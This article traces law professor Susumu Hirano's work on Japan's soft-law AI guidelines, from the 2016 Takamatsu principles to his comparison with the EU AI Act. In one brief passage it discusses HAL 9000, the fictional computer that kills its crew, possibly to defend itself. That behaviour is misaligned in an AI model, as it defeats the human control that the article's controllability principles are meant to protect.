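# Susumu Hirano on Japan's Approach to AI Ethics and Regulation

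## Hirano and Japan's first AI guidelines, 2016–2017

Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University in Tokyo, argues that Japan developed its own approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI). He says the European Union restricts AI as a precaution before anyone has proved harm, the United States leaves developers free, and Japan guides them with norms that carry no legal penalty. Hirano helped write those norms.

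In Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1]* (2026), an interview with a Japanese science news site, Hirano contrasts non-binding instruments such as guidelines and policy recommendations, which lawyers call soft law, with hard law, meaning binding legislation backed by legal sanctions. The EU AI Act is hard law because it sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and punishes breaches. The draft guidelines for AI developers that came out of a Japanese ministry's expert conference in July 2017 are soft law, so a developer who ignores them faces no fine.

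### From product liability to AI policy

According to his Chuo University profile, *平野 晋 Susumu Hirano*, Hirano joined Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru cars, in 1984. He worked in its legal department on product liability suits, which concern harm from defective goods. He took a master's degree at Cornell, qualified as a New York attorney and, after short spells at two law firms, moved to the NTT telecommunications group. He was general counsel of its mobile phone company, NTT DoCoMo, from 2000 to 2004 and has taught at Chuo since then.

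Hirano has written books on American contracts and torts (civil wrongs), and he wants Japan to borrow from American law. Under the main American test, a product's design is defective if the maker unreasonably failed to adopt a reasonable alternative. The Japanese statute defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety it ordinarily should have. He prefers the American test because it gives makers a reason to keep looking for better designs.

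American tort law also gave Hirano a way to think about how strict a rule should be. *ＡＩのELSI*, a set of slides he prepared for Japan's Cabinet Office on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, returns to a distinction from his 2006 book on torts. Where both sides can prevent an accident, as with a burn from spilt coffee, liability for negligence makes people take care. Where only one side can, as when a firm demolishes a building with dynamite in a residential area, the law imposes strict liability. The firm must pay however careful it was, which discourages the activity itself. On this reasoning, a harsh rule reduces the activity along with the harm, and Hirano has long worried that such rules would discourage AI.

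Hirano's government work on AI began in 2016, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications, made him deputy chair of an expert conference on AI. That October he became chair of the subcommittee on development principles at the conference that succeeded it. He later sat on the Cabinet Office council that drew up Japan's 2019 human-centric AI principles, and was one of Japan's representatives in the OECD's expert group on AI. He was still chairing MIC's study group on AI governance in February 2026, as its minutes show (MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 29 回） 議事概要* (2026)).

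### The Takamatsu principles

MIC had begun in early 2015 with a panel of twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives, but no lawyers, according to Souichirou Kozuka's *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018), a legal analysis by a professor at Gakushuin University in Tokyo. The conference that followed in February 2016 was much larger and included a few lawyers. Its subject was "AI networking", the spread of AI systems that connect to one another and act together. Its members hoped for a "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live in harmony with such networks and exchange data and knowledge freely and safely.

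Japan held the G7 presidency in 2016 and hosted its information and communications ministers at Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. Two weeks earlier, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) had reported that the government wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". It also mentioned predictions that AI would overtake the human brain by 2045, and fears of programs that run out of control or leak personal information.

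The ministers received something milder. In a one-page handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, MIC called for discussions on an international guideline that researchers and developers would take into account, with the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as a reference. It proposed eight principles:

- Transparency: make it possible to explain and verify how the AI system behaves.
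- User assistance: help users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
- Controllability: make sure that humans can control the system.
- Security: make the system robust and dependable.
- Safety: take care that it does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
- Privacy: take care that it does not infringe their privacy.
- Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.
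- Accountability: answer to users and other people with a stake in the system.

Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano gives speech at Carnegie Endowment in D.C* (2017) reports that the expert panels' results won approval at the meeting after the minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed them. Kozuka writes only that Takaichi introduced the draft and proposed an international debate in a forum such as the OECD. The handout was a request to begin discussions, so approving it did not commit anyone to the principles themselves. The debate did follow, and a member of a later international expert body, in an article from Keio University, credits the eight principles with starting the discussions that led to the OECD's AI principles of 2019.

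### What the principles left unsolved

At the first meeting of his subcommittee, on 8 November 2016, Hirano showed how little the eight short principles settle by applying them to a thought experiment called the bridge problem. A school bus swerves in front of a self-driving car on a bridge. The car can drive straight on and kill 30 to 40 children and their driver, or turn aside and kill its only occupant. In his slides for the meeting, *AI-NW研究開発８原則とロボット工学３原則*, Hirano (2016) noted that a utilitarian might sacrifice the occupant, while a manufacturer would tend to protect its customer.

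Several of the principles apply to the case. A manufacturer that secretly programmed its cars always to save the occupant would violate the transparency principle, and one that fixed the choice in advance would override occupants who would rather spare the children. The safety principle does not resolve the dilemma, because both options kill someone. Hirano compared it with the first of the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being and so leads to the same problem. He added that principles can conflict, as safety and privacy sometimes do, and that the word "ethics" covers theories that often disagree.

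Hirano then discussed two risks he thought peculiar to AI and robots, uncontrollability and untraceability. If a machine acts in ways its makers could not foresee, a court may find neither negligence nor a close enough causal link to the harm, leaving the victim with nobody to sue, a problem lawyers call a liability gap. Untraceability is the inability to find out afterwards why a machine did what it did. Hirano's example was a 2013 ruling by a federal court in California on a Toyota Camry that had accelerated suddenly. Either the driver had pressed the wrong pedal or the car had malfunctioned. Because Toyota's software kept no record of its own failures, the court held that the missing evidence of a specific software fault was "merely inconclusive" and did not decide the matter for Toyota. Hirano argued that traceability also matters for safety, since engineers cannot correct an error whose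 cause they cannot find.

In MIC's minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会 第１回 議事概要* (2016), a member named Ohya objected to the bridge problem, saying that humans cannot solve it either and that demanding more of AI than of people would hinder its growth. His main concern was that someone should answer for the damage after an accident, and he thought principles were necessary for that.

### The argument from public anxiety

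Two months later, on 12 January 2017, Hirano took the proposal to Washington, where he gave the opening keynote at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's half-day conference, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S.-Japan Alliance Engagement* (2017). He outlined the Japanese policy and, according to Chuo University, the need to win approval for it from the United States and other countries.

Hirano's theme was that what engineers can do differs from what they may do. He acknowledged that engineers might distrust lawyers on whether guiding principles, or soft law, hold back the development of AI. He quoted an old jibe that engineers enlarge the pie while lawyers only decide how to carve it. His answer was that the public needs persuading to accept AI, and that soft law could help. People fear that AI is uncontrollable, unpredictable and opaque, and that it will bring mass unemployment and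 a "singularity" around 2045, when it would outstrip human intelligence. The government had an interest in public acceptance because Prime Minister Shinzo Abe was counting on AI to help raise Japan's annual output to 600 trillion yen.

Hirano repeated the argument in Tokyo on 16 February, at the subcommittee's third meeting. MIC's minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会 第３回 議事概要* (2017), record his reply to the fear that guidelines would turn into regulation and obstruct development. He said that many people are anxious about AI, and that neither development nor adoption will advance until that anxiety lifts. He argued that guidelines would speed up both if they helped to dispel it.

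This is an attractive argument for a lawyer to put to engineers, because it presents restraint as a way to achieve growth. It is also a doubtful prediction about public opinion, because people have to hear of the guidelines and then trust developers to follow rules that nobody enforces. Hirano concedes in *SOFTLAW V. HARDLAW*, a later set of slides, that lack of enforceability is the drawback of soft law. In the interview with Science Portal, he recalls that after years of guidelines many people still told pollsters they were worried about AI, and that the government responded by considering legislation. The polls don't support his prediction, though they can't show how people would have felt without the guidelines, and AI itself changed a great deal in the meantime.

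Companies objected instead to the draft's strictness. At the February meeting, Kuze, the member from IBM Japan, said that the draft had become looser but still seemed too strict to him. Hori, the subcommittee's technical adviser, thought that commenters had mistaken the text for binding domestic regulation. He warned that if Japan had no AI governance at all, its companies might be shut out of American and European markets. Another member, Itakura, doubted that the public would ever understand the difference between the draft and binding regulation, since a ministry was writing it.

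The dispute peaked on 20 July 2017, when a joint meeting of two subcommittees debated whether the definition of AI could include "general" AI, meaning systems that are not limited to particular tasks. The minutes are MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開発原則分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会 議事概要* (2017). IBM's delegate, Yamamoto, wanted general AI left out. He argued that it lay in the distant future and that even non-binding guidelines can chill research once people try to comply with them. Ohya answered that rules for something so distant could hardly hamper anyone now, and that general AI was likely to be the more dangerous kind because its behaviour would be harder to predict. Itakura argued that a lack of guidelines could also chill research, because researchers would face company lawyers and university ethics committees who knew little about AI and might be stricter still.

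At the same meeting, Kondo, who judged the principles from the user's side, called them common sense and said that developers who refused to endorse them would make users uneasy. Kondo was describing Hirano's mechanism in reverse. The idea of a Japanese middle way also had a supporter in industry before the guidelines came out. Google's delegate, Yamaguchi, urged Japan at the meeting to lean towards neither the United States nor Europe and to lead international rule-making from the middle.

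### The 2017 draft and its critics

Eight days later, MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) announced the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". The draft kept the eight Takamatsu principles and added a ninth, collaboration, at the start of the list. Under this principle, developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. Kozuka sorts the other eight into six that reduce risk and two, user assistance and accountability, that make AI acceptable to users. Hirano's concern with acceptance therefore corresponds to two of the draft's principles.

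Comments attached to the principles explained them in more detail. Under controllability, developers should test a system before use and consider human supervision and ways to shut the system down or disconnect it from the network. Under transparency, they should pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments. Kozuka reads this principle as applying even to a system that becomes harmful through learning after its developer has finished the code. On this reading, the developer should have made it possible to check afterwards how the system learned. Under accountability, developers should give users the information they need to choose and use a system, explain its technical characteristics, and involve stakeholders through dialogue.

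Kozuka classes Japan's approach as "state-induced self-regulation". The government convened the drafters and then left compliance to developers. The Asilomar principles, a well-known list from early 2017, were also non-binding, but academics and industry leaders had drawn them up privately. Kozuka finds the Japanese pattern in other fields where the country has no statute yet and fears that an early law would stifle a new technology. Like Hirano, he gives public trust as one purpose of this kind of self-regulation. Japan's choice of soft law for AI also followed earlier legal practice, since Kozuka points out that Japanese law has seldom used strict liability to win consent for new technologies, with mining and nuclear power as rare exceptions.

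He criticises the drafters for avoiding the question of liability, although a lawyer might well find a developer liable for neglecting the recommended tests. He also criticises them for requesting safety, security and privacy "by design" without mentioning enforcement. He adds that their emphasis on explanation could even suggest that a developer who has explained a system owes nothing more, and that the user bears the risk of whatever it does. Kozuka suspects that the guidelines would serve developers as a "safe harbour". Compliance might not free them from liability, but it would help show that they had acted without bad motives.

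The omission of liability is odd, since the subcommittee's chair had begun with the liability gap and Ohya had wanted principles so that somebody would answer for accidents. According to Kozuka, the drafters did not want to prejudge the legal standards. Other parts of government took up some of the question. In March 2018, a transport ministry study group concluded that the existing liability scheme for car accidents needed some changes for self-driving vehicles but no radical restructuring.

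Kozuka also looked for Japanese cultural influence in the draft, given the common belief that the Japanese love robots, and found "no trace" of it. He thought this was sensible, since such influence would not have helped a text meant to lead a global debate. The guidelines kept the word "draft" in their title, but MIC and the economy ministry treated them as part of Japan's policy. In April 2024 the two ministries merged them with two later sets into a single document for businesses, as they explain in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

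## Robots, coexistence and human-centric AI, 2017–2021

In November 2017, four months after MIC released the draft guidelines, Hirano published *Robot Law*, whose subtitle gives its aim as the coexistence of AI and humans. He enlarged the book in 2019 and 2024. Hirano uses the Japanese word for coexistence, *kyōsei*, more in connection with danger than with the idea of robots as companions, which the word can also suggest.

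In his slides on product liability for robots, *ロボットの製造物責任* (2018), Hirano explains the need for robot law with Asimov's remark that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom. His law-review article *汎用ＡＩのソフトローと〈法と文学〉* (2020) gives the field three tasks: predicting future dangers, preparing for them and protecting people from them. On this view, people can live with robots, whether or not they are fond of them, if they foresee the dangers and reduce them in time.

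### The book and its reception

Ikeda (2021), a doctoral student at Osaka University who reviewed the 2019 edition, describes its structure. An introductory chapter explains what robot law is and why society needs it. Chapters 1 to 4 cover the origins and culture of robots, their definition, their features and their types. Chapter 5, which Ikeda thinks is probably the most important, presents the core of the subject through two problems, uncontrollability and opacity. Chapter 6 discusses robots and consciousness, and chapter 7 collects the results of expert councils on AI principles in Japan and abroad.

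Hirano had raised uncontrollability, and the liability gap it can create, at his subcommittee's first meeting in 2016. Opacity, the inability to see how a system reaches its decisions, also makes it harder to hold anyone liable. American courts consider whether an accident was foreseeable when deciding whether a maker's fault was a close enough cause of it. In the 2018 slides, Hirano asks whether anyone could foresee an accident caused by a car whose AI has both defects.

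Ikeda had expected an argument about how the law should change as people come to live with robots, but he found mainly court rulings, principles and guidelines. He thought the book contained a lot of information but had too little explanation for an introduction and too many viewpoints for a specialist work. He still called it essential for beginners because the field was so new. His complaint is serious for a book with that subtitle, because legislators need more than a catalogue of dangers and guidelines to decide what to enact.

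Ikeda most admired Hirano's defence of the AI principles as common sense. Hirano answers those who say such principles would stifle robotics by citing nuclear power, a technology that can do society great harm. He writes that Japan experienced this threat in the Second World War and again in the 2011 earthquake. In the 2020 article, he warns that companies that ignore the humanities and social sciences may repeat the failure that allowed developers to build the nuclear bomb.

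The comparison is a good reason to take precautions before a technology spreads, but a weaker one for relying on soft law. Nuclear power is one of the rare cases in which, according to Kozuka, Japan imposes strict liability, so the precedent supports firmer rules than the ones Hirano was defending.

### Is Japan friendlier to robots?

In his 2021 slides, Hirano contrasts scientists, who put the advance of knowledge first, with policymakers, who put public safety first. Other authors, not Hirano, make the wider claim that Japanese culture is unusually friendly to robots.

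Jecker and Nakazawa (2022), in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, make the fullest case. Western robots began as a menace in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, where they set out to exterminate humanity, and remained one in films such as *The Terminator*. Postwar Japan had Mighty Atom, the boy robot known abroad as Astro Boy, who protects people, and later the helpful robot cat Doraemon. Jecker and Nakazawa also point to Japan's religious traditions, which find gods or buddha-nature in objects, and its ageing society, which hopes robots will make up for labour shortages.

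A 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues covered 84 documents on AI ethics. Most endorsed transparency, justice, the avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Fewer mentioned beneficence, freedom, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. Jecker and Nakazawa match the first group of principles to Western caution and the second to Japanese optimism. They conclude that Japanese values are under-represented and propose guidelines that combine the two.

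The link between caution and the West is doubtful. By Kozuka's count, six of the eight Takamatsu principles, which the Japanese government's experts wrote in 2016, are meant to reduce risk.

One explanation is that official policy and popular culture differ. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, which compares China, Japan and South Korea, Gal (2019) finds that Japanese society "actively seeks and creates partner-like AI and robots", while the government's principles tend to treat them as tools. Gal cites the Buddhist funerals that owners held for more than 800 of Sony's Aibo robot dogs, and a company that sells a holographic "virtual wife". She also cites the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which would require an AI to follow the same rules as the society's human members before it could become "a member or quasi-member of society".

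These examples show that some people in Japan want robot companions, but not how common the wish is. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo told Gal that much of the current fascination comes from the hope that robots will help with elderly care and a slowing economy. People can hold that hope without thinking of a robot as a friend.

The most recent survey evidence goes against the popular belief. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high and described an encounter with it. When asked to rate their acceptance of such robots in their city from 1 to 7, the Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44, a small difference that was only just statistically significant. The Japanese reported clearly more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and more emotional threat (3.19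 against 2.38), though also slightly more enjoyment. The two groups did not differ significantly in how humanlike they wanted robots to be, which fits poorly with the idea that the Japanese have a special taste for partner-like machines. However, the study used only one picture of a cleaning robot, and attitudes to a companion robot could differ.

Japan looks less worried than the United States about AI in general. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, using phone interviews in Japan. Across 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was roughly half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, a group that does not include Japan.

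Jecker and Nakazawa cite a 2020 Pew study in which 65% of respondents in Japan said AI had been good for society, compared with 47% in the United States. The figure was 72% in Singapore, 69% in South Korea, 67% in India and 66% in Taiwan. Japan was the least enthusiastic of these five Asian publics, and its answer can be explained without its robot heroes. The polls are evidence that people in Japan and the United States view AI differently, but they do not establish that the Japanese particularly love robots.

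### Why lawyers should reason from stories

Hirano uses fiction mostly as a warning. In his slides *AI's ELSI* (2021), he describes *Godzilla* (1954) as a protest against nuclear weapons, made when Japanese people hesitated to criticise the United States openly. He also lists *Dr. Strangelove*, *The Terminator* and the Japanese animated film *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, whose Giant Warrior he reads as a metaphor for nuclear arms. The Japanese and American films in his list all carry the same kind of message.

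Hirano reasons in the 2020 article that people can prepare for a danger only if they foresee it in some detail. Otherwise they will not think of a countermeasure, or will refuse to pay for one. He says stories make a danger feel real in a way that abstract descriptions rarely do. A student who hears that AI "lacks controllability" may memorise the phrase for the exam without seeing why it matters, but will understand after watching the opening of *RoboCop*, in which a prototype security robot malfunctions at a board meeting and shoots a young executive dead.

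HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, illustrates both central problems in *Robot Law*. The crew loses control of HAL, which kills astronauts, and its motive is unclear. Hirano notes three competing explanations: HAL was removing an obstacle to the mission, it was defending itself, or its orders contradicted one another.

Hirano connects this use of fiction with teaching in American law schools, where a professor invents a case, usually beginning with "suppose", and asks students to apply a rule to it. Philosophers do something similar in thought experiments, including the bridge problem that Hirano put to his subcommittee. He also draws on the American field of law and literature, and supervised the Japanese translation of a book on it by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar.

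Hirano also argues on commercial grounds that AI companies should listen to fears that come from films, since frightened customers will not buy their products. He draws an analogy with scholars of law and film, who advise lawyers to take popular images of the law seriously because the people who hold them are future clients and jurors. In the 2018 slides, he adds that popular images of robots can affect liability. The public had an image of robots before there were robots to buy, and that image affects what people expect of the real product. Under the Japanese test for defects, such expectations can influence a court's decision. He cites a 2012 Osaka High Court ruling on konjac jelly, in which the judges considered what consumers knew about the product before finding no defect.

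Hirano accepts that stories can mislead and borrows a limit from the American rules of evidence. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. He would allow a story only if its value as proof is greater than the prejudice it creates, which is a stricter test than Rule 403.

A film, however, proves very little about how likely an event is. *RoboCop* would be just as frightening if such malfunctions were impossible. Hirano's best example of a story that changed minds is a true one, the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in 2020, which moved people as no general statement about discrimination had. Invented cases are good for testing whether a rule covers a situation and for making people think of situations they had overlooked, but someone still has to find out how probable those situations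 are.

### Should guidelines cover general AI?

One of Hirano's 2021 slides states that artificial general intelligence should not be subject to soft law, "much less hard law", because it is only a hypothesis. Read alone, the slide could easily be mistaken for Hirano's own position, but it cites Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI start-up, and Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation. On the next slide, Hirano quotes Posner's observation that scientists "want to advance scientific knowledge rather than to protect society from science". Posner says that public safety is not scientists' business and sometimes competes with it, though he does not accuse them of being indifferent to safety.

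In the 2020 article, the first view clearly belongs to Hirano's opponents. He wants the guidelines to cover general AI, and much of the article responds to the companies that did not want this.

Preferred Networks argued in 2018 that nobody could see a technical route to general AI. It said that discussions that start from fiction may distract people from AI's real risks because they are easy to follow. Its example was a story by another MIC team about a family with a humanlike household robot, which Hirano replies he had nothing to do with. A Keidanren task force complained that existing AI principles dwelt on risks, some of them from technology with no prospect of being built. It warned that rules could delay useful work, as guidelines on human embryonic stem cells had delayed research in Japan. Hirano objects that the task force quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on humanity's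 need for AI but left out the warnings of Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

MIC's experts had already decided to cover general AI in their own guidelines. IBM's delegate had asked the joint meeting to leave it out, and the full conference considered and rejected the request five days later, on 25 July 2017. Hirano told the conference that an exclusion would mean developers of general AI need not follow the nine principles at all. Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, said that a very uncertain technology is normally included at first and removed once its safety is clear. He also passed on a worry that companies might escape the principles by calling their products general AI. One company's representative thought inclusion acceptable because the guidelines were not binding and would remain under review.

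In the article Hirano also argues that if developers wait until general AI is nearly here before they consider its safety, they will have to improvise, and he doubts that they would manage in time. According to an American law article he quotes, people cannot fully understand general AI until they have built it, which makes the problem worse. It is also hard to write useful rules for something nobody understands. Hirano's answer is that developers should at least follow common-sense principles that they ought to follow anyway.

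Hirano has the stronger argument in this dispute. The companies' objection depended on how remote general AI looked in 2018, so it weakens as systems become more general. Non-binding principles would also do little harm if general AI never arrives. Hirano gives too little weight to the warning about distraction, though a story need not distract. For example, he uses the film *Elysium*, in which robot officials mistreat a man because of his criminal record, to discuss software that American courts were already using in sentencing and parole. Critics accused that software of bias against Black defendants.

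Ohya's rule of including a technology until it proves safe resembles the precautionary principle, which Hirano associates with the EU. In this case, however, the rule determined only which technologies the soft law would cover.

### The human-centric principles and the OECD

Preferred Networks and Keidanren had directed their objections to the Cabinet Office council that drew up Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI between April 2018 and March 2019. "Human-centric" here means that AI should serve human dignity and choice and stay under human control. The principles also had an economic purpose. *An Introduction to Robots and Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* quotes the government as calling AI a key technology for rescuing society from problems such as a falling birthrate, an ageing population and a labour shortage.

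According to Gal, the council's members warned in their draft against over-dependence on AI and robots and insisted that people keep their dignity when using them as tools. They also wanted to redesign every aspect of Japanese society for AI, including its industry, its government and "its citizen's character". These aims are hard to combine because a society rebuilt around AI will struggle not to depend on it.

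Hirano says that he was the first to propose one passage of the principles, which asks developers to learn some social science, ethics and other humanities as well as the technology. He hoped that this would include law and literature, as well as thought experiments, so that engineers would also learn from fiction, though this is not obvious from the passage. The proposal shows that he expected soft law to work by changing what developers know and notice before they build anything.

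During the same months, Hirano took part in the OECD's expert group on AI, which met in Paris in September and November 2018 and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019. The OECD adopted its AI principles that May with the support of 42 countries, and the G20 agreed its own in June. In his slides, Hirano presents this as a path from Japan through the G7 and the OECD to the G20. The dates are consistent with his account, but so many governments negotiated the text that it is impossible to tell from it how much Japan or any one expert contributed.

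Hirano reads the OECD's phrase "trustworthy AI" as a message that the people behind AI should work to remove the public's anxiety. He made the same argument in Washington in 2017, and on this reading the OECD now supports it.

### Do "human-centric" and "coexistence" conflict?

Ohya, who also sat on the Cabinet Office council, told Gal that the Japanese seem to distinguish less sharply than Westerners between human beings and AI or robots, which might make them less human-centric. He and other members saw the human-centric framing as a way to communicate and reach agreement with Western countries. He had also encouraged the council to consider recognising AI and robots as legal persons.

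If Ohya is right, the official term was partly diplomatic, and "coexistence" may be closer to how some of the drafters thought. But this is one member's recollection, and Hirano's writings suggest otherwise. In the 2020 article, Hirano names human-centric AI as the goal and explains it as a way to keep AI from making people unhappy. He treats even legal personality as a practical tool rather than a way to make a car a member of society. In the 2021 slides, he wonders whether a self-driving vehicle might contain a legal entity with enough capital to compensate victims, as an alternative to lawsuits that are expensive and may blame the wrong person.

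Hirano sees coexistence and human-centric AI as compatible because people remain in charge of the life they share with machines. The two ideas no longer agree when the machine is meant to be a companion. Gal describes a paradox in which designers make a tool look and behave like a partner, then regard it as a problem when users become attached. A care robot's elderly owner could come to depend on it more each year even if it obeyed every command and explained every decision, and so avoided both of the dangers at the centre of *Robot Law*.

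## The comparison with the EU and the US, and the case against early binding law, from 2019

In the 2019 edition of *Robot Law*, Hirano set out a comparison of Europe, the United States and Japan that he still uses. Europe follows the precautionary principle, the view that governments may restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The United States follows permissionless innovation, which the Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* defines as the presumption that entrepreneurs may develop new technologies "without legal interference". Japan issues non-binding norms.

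Hirano presented the scheme at MIC's annual forum in March 2021 and March 2022. According to the official summary of the first talk, MIC's *Global Forum on AI Network Society* (2021), he said that Japan could contribute to the OECD and G20 principles partly because its soft law was midway between the other two approaches.

### The legal history behind the scheme

In *AI's ELSI*, his slides for the 2021 talk, Hirano traces the difference to legal tradition. Continental European law consists mainly of statutes, on the model of the Napoleonic Code, so legislators set rules before harm occurs. American law grew out of court decisions, and a court acts only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Japan drew heavily on continental law before the Second World War and on American law after it, so on this account a middle position suits Japan.

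The history is suggestive, but it explains less than it seems to. Hirano puts a question mark beside the United Kingdom, a case-law country that belonged to the EU for decades. His comparison of product liability laws, the field he knows best, also fits the pattern poorly, because postwar Japan ended up closer to Europe than to the United States. American lawyers set out liability without fault for defective products in 1965, Europe adopted its directive in 1985 and Japan passed its statute in 1994. By 1998 the Americans had moved towards a fault-based test for design defects, while Japan kept a definition of "defect" close to the European one.

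The American approach of waiting for harm also works only if courts can hold someone responsible afterwards. Hirano warned in 2016 that courts might not be able to do this when machines are uncontrollable and untraceable, so the approach is riskier for AI than for older products.

### Moving targets and rigid rules

By the time of the 2022 talk, Hirano had a specific law to discuss. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and Hirano summarised its four tiers:

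- Prohibited uses, such as subliminal manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places.
- High-risk systems, which include safety components of certain products and systems that affect fundamental rights. These carry the strictest duties.
- Systems that interact with people, detect emotions or generate deepfakes, which carry duties of transparency.
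- Everything else, for which the EU would encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

The lowest tier is soft law, so even the proposal Hirano used as his example of hard law combined the two.

His first objection was that emerging technologies are "moving targets". A technology may soon become obsolete, and a binding law written for it then stops working. Generative AI is good evidence for this. As the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2024) points out, its current success was difficult to predict in 2021, when discussion of the EU AI Act began.

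Supporters of the proposal could answer that the draft regulated applications of AI rather than AI itself, as IBM's head of AI ethics, Francesca Rossi, noted at the 2022 forum, according to the official summary, MIC's *Global Forum on AI Network Society 2022* (2022). A rule about software that screens job applicants can still apply after the way the software works changes. This approach helps less with a general-purpose model, which has no single application. Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024) explain in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* that the EU institutions had to add duties for such models before they reached agreement in December 2023. Their paper is a proposal by lawyers and an academic for a working group of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party.

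Binding law doesn't have to contain all the technical detail. Fumiko Kudo, who sat with Hirano on the Cabinet Office's AI study group in 2024, accepted that a statute that describes today's technology too closely may lose its practical effect. She suggested leaving the detail to government ordinances and technical standards, which are easier to update. The statute would still have to be specific enough to guide those rules and keep officials democratically accountable. This answers much of Hirano's objection, but the law would then depend on people finishing the standards in time.

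### Would early law cost lives?

Hirano also argued that early hard law can deter too much and hold back innovation that would save many people. ECDPM's *Can Japan teach Europe how to balance AI development with democratic values?*, a podcast with the Japanese AI policy expert Hiroki Habuka, gives a version of this argument with figures. If self-driving cars were 90% safer than human drivers, they could cut annual road deaths from 2,500 to 250. A regulator who banned any machine that might kill someone would prevent the 250 deaths involving self-driving cars, but the 2,500 deaths a year with human drivers would continue.

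The example is a strong objection to a rule that demands perfect safety, but a much weaker one to binding rules in general, because a law could require a manufacturer to show that its car is safer than a human driver. Someone has to establish the 90% figure before the public can rely on it, and mandatory testing is one way to do that.

Hiroyuki Sanbe (2023), in *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, a lawyer's presentation to a Japanese business federation, also uses self-driving cars to ask whether regulation is a necessity or a nuisance. He imagines a company selling today's models as they are, and one of them hitting a pedestrian or a cyclist. The example is a reminder to consider the people injured when a technology is released too early, as well as those in Hirano's argument, whom a delayed technology fails to save.

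### Fear, probability and the Hand formula

Hirano suspected that some of the demand for early law came from fear. He cited the 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, in which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes probability neglect, the tendency of frightened people to think about how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. Hirano added that fear makes people overlook a technology's benefits too. His example was the refusal of some countries to import food from Fukushima even when it was not radioactive.

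Against fear he set cost-benefit analysis, in the form of the Hand formula, a test for negligence that takes its name from the American judge Learned Hand. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the loss if that harm occurs. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose a precaution costs 2 million yen and removes a risk of losing 100 million yen. If the probability of the loss is 1%, the expected loss is 1 million yen, so the law does not require the precaution. At 3%, the expected loss is 3 million yen, and a maker who omits the precaution is negligent. The threshold is 2%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the precaution. People who neglect probability consider only the 100 million yen and may demand any precaution that costs less than that.

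Hirano asked whether the EU's proposal was reasonable "in each and every aspect" by this standard. That is a fair question to ask of any regulation, but the formula needs a value for P, and a new technology may have no accident record from which to estimate it. If experts' estimates ran from 1% to 3% in the illustration, the formula could support either side, depending on the estimate used. Someone must then decide who bears the consequences of that uncertainty, and the precautionary principle is one way to decide. The formula also assumes that any loss can be compared with the cost of preventing it, which is easier to do for a damaged car than for a violated right.

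The argument is in tension with Hirano's use of science fiction. He recommends films because they make a danger feel real, but people tend to neglect probability when a danger is vivid. He borrows a rule of evidence that excludes stories whose prejudicial effect outweighs their value as proof. This reduces the tension, but someone must first judge the probability soberly to apply the rule.

### Must Japan share European values?

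Hirano also argued that regions perceive risks differently. People in Japan may rank nuclear power among the greatest risks, he said, while Europeans and Americans may rank it lower. He concluded that Japan "does not have to share the European values in each and every aspect".

This argument is hard to reconcile with the Fukushima example, where Hirano treated foreign perceptions of a risk as a mistake that science could correct. If perceptions can be mistaken, a difference in perception between regions doesn't by itself justify different laws. The argument is better when it concerns values, because people can disagree about those without anyone having the facts wrong.

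His main example of such a disagreement was the choice a self-driving car might face in an unavoidable crash, a version of the bridge problem he had put to his subcommittee in 2016. A German government ethics commission published rules on automated driving in 2017. Hirano read them as close to absolute deontology, the view that some acts are wrong regardless of their consequences. He compared them with the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey published in *Nature* in 2018, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare.

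The passages Hirano quoted from the survey article compare public opinion with the ninth German rule. The rule leaves open whether programmers may have a car sacrifice a few people to save many, and respondents strongly supported doing so. The rule also forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, but respondents strongly preferred to spare the young. The four characters they spared most were a baby, a little girl, a little boy and a pregnant woman. The survey's organisers warned that officials who give children no special status must explain why and must expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they did not conclude that governments should obey public opinion.

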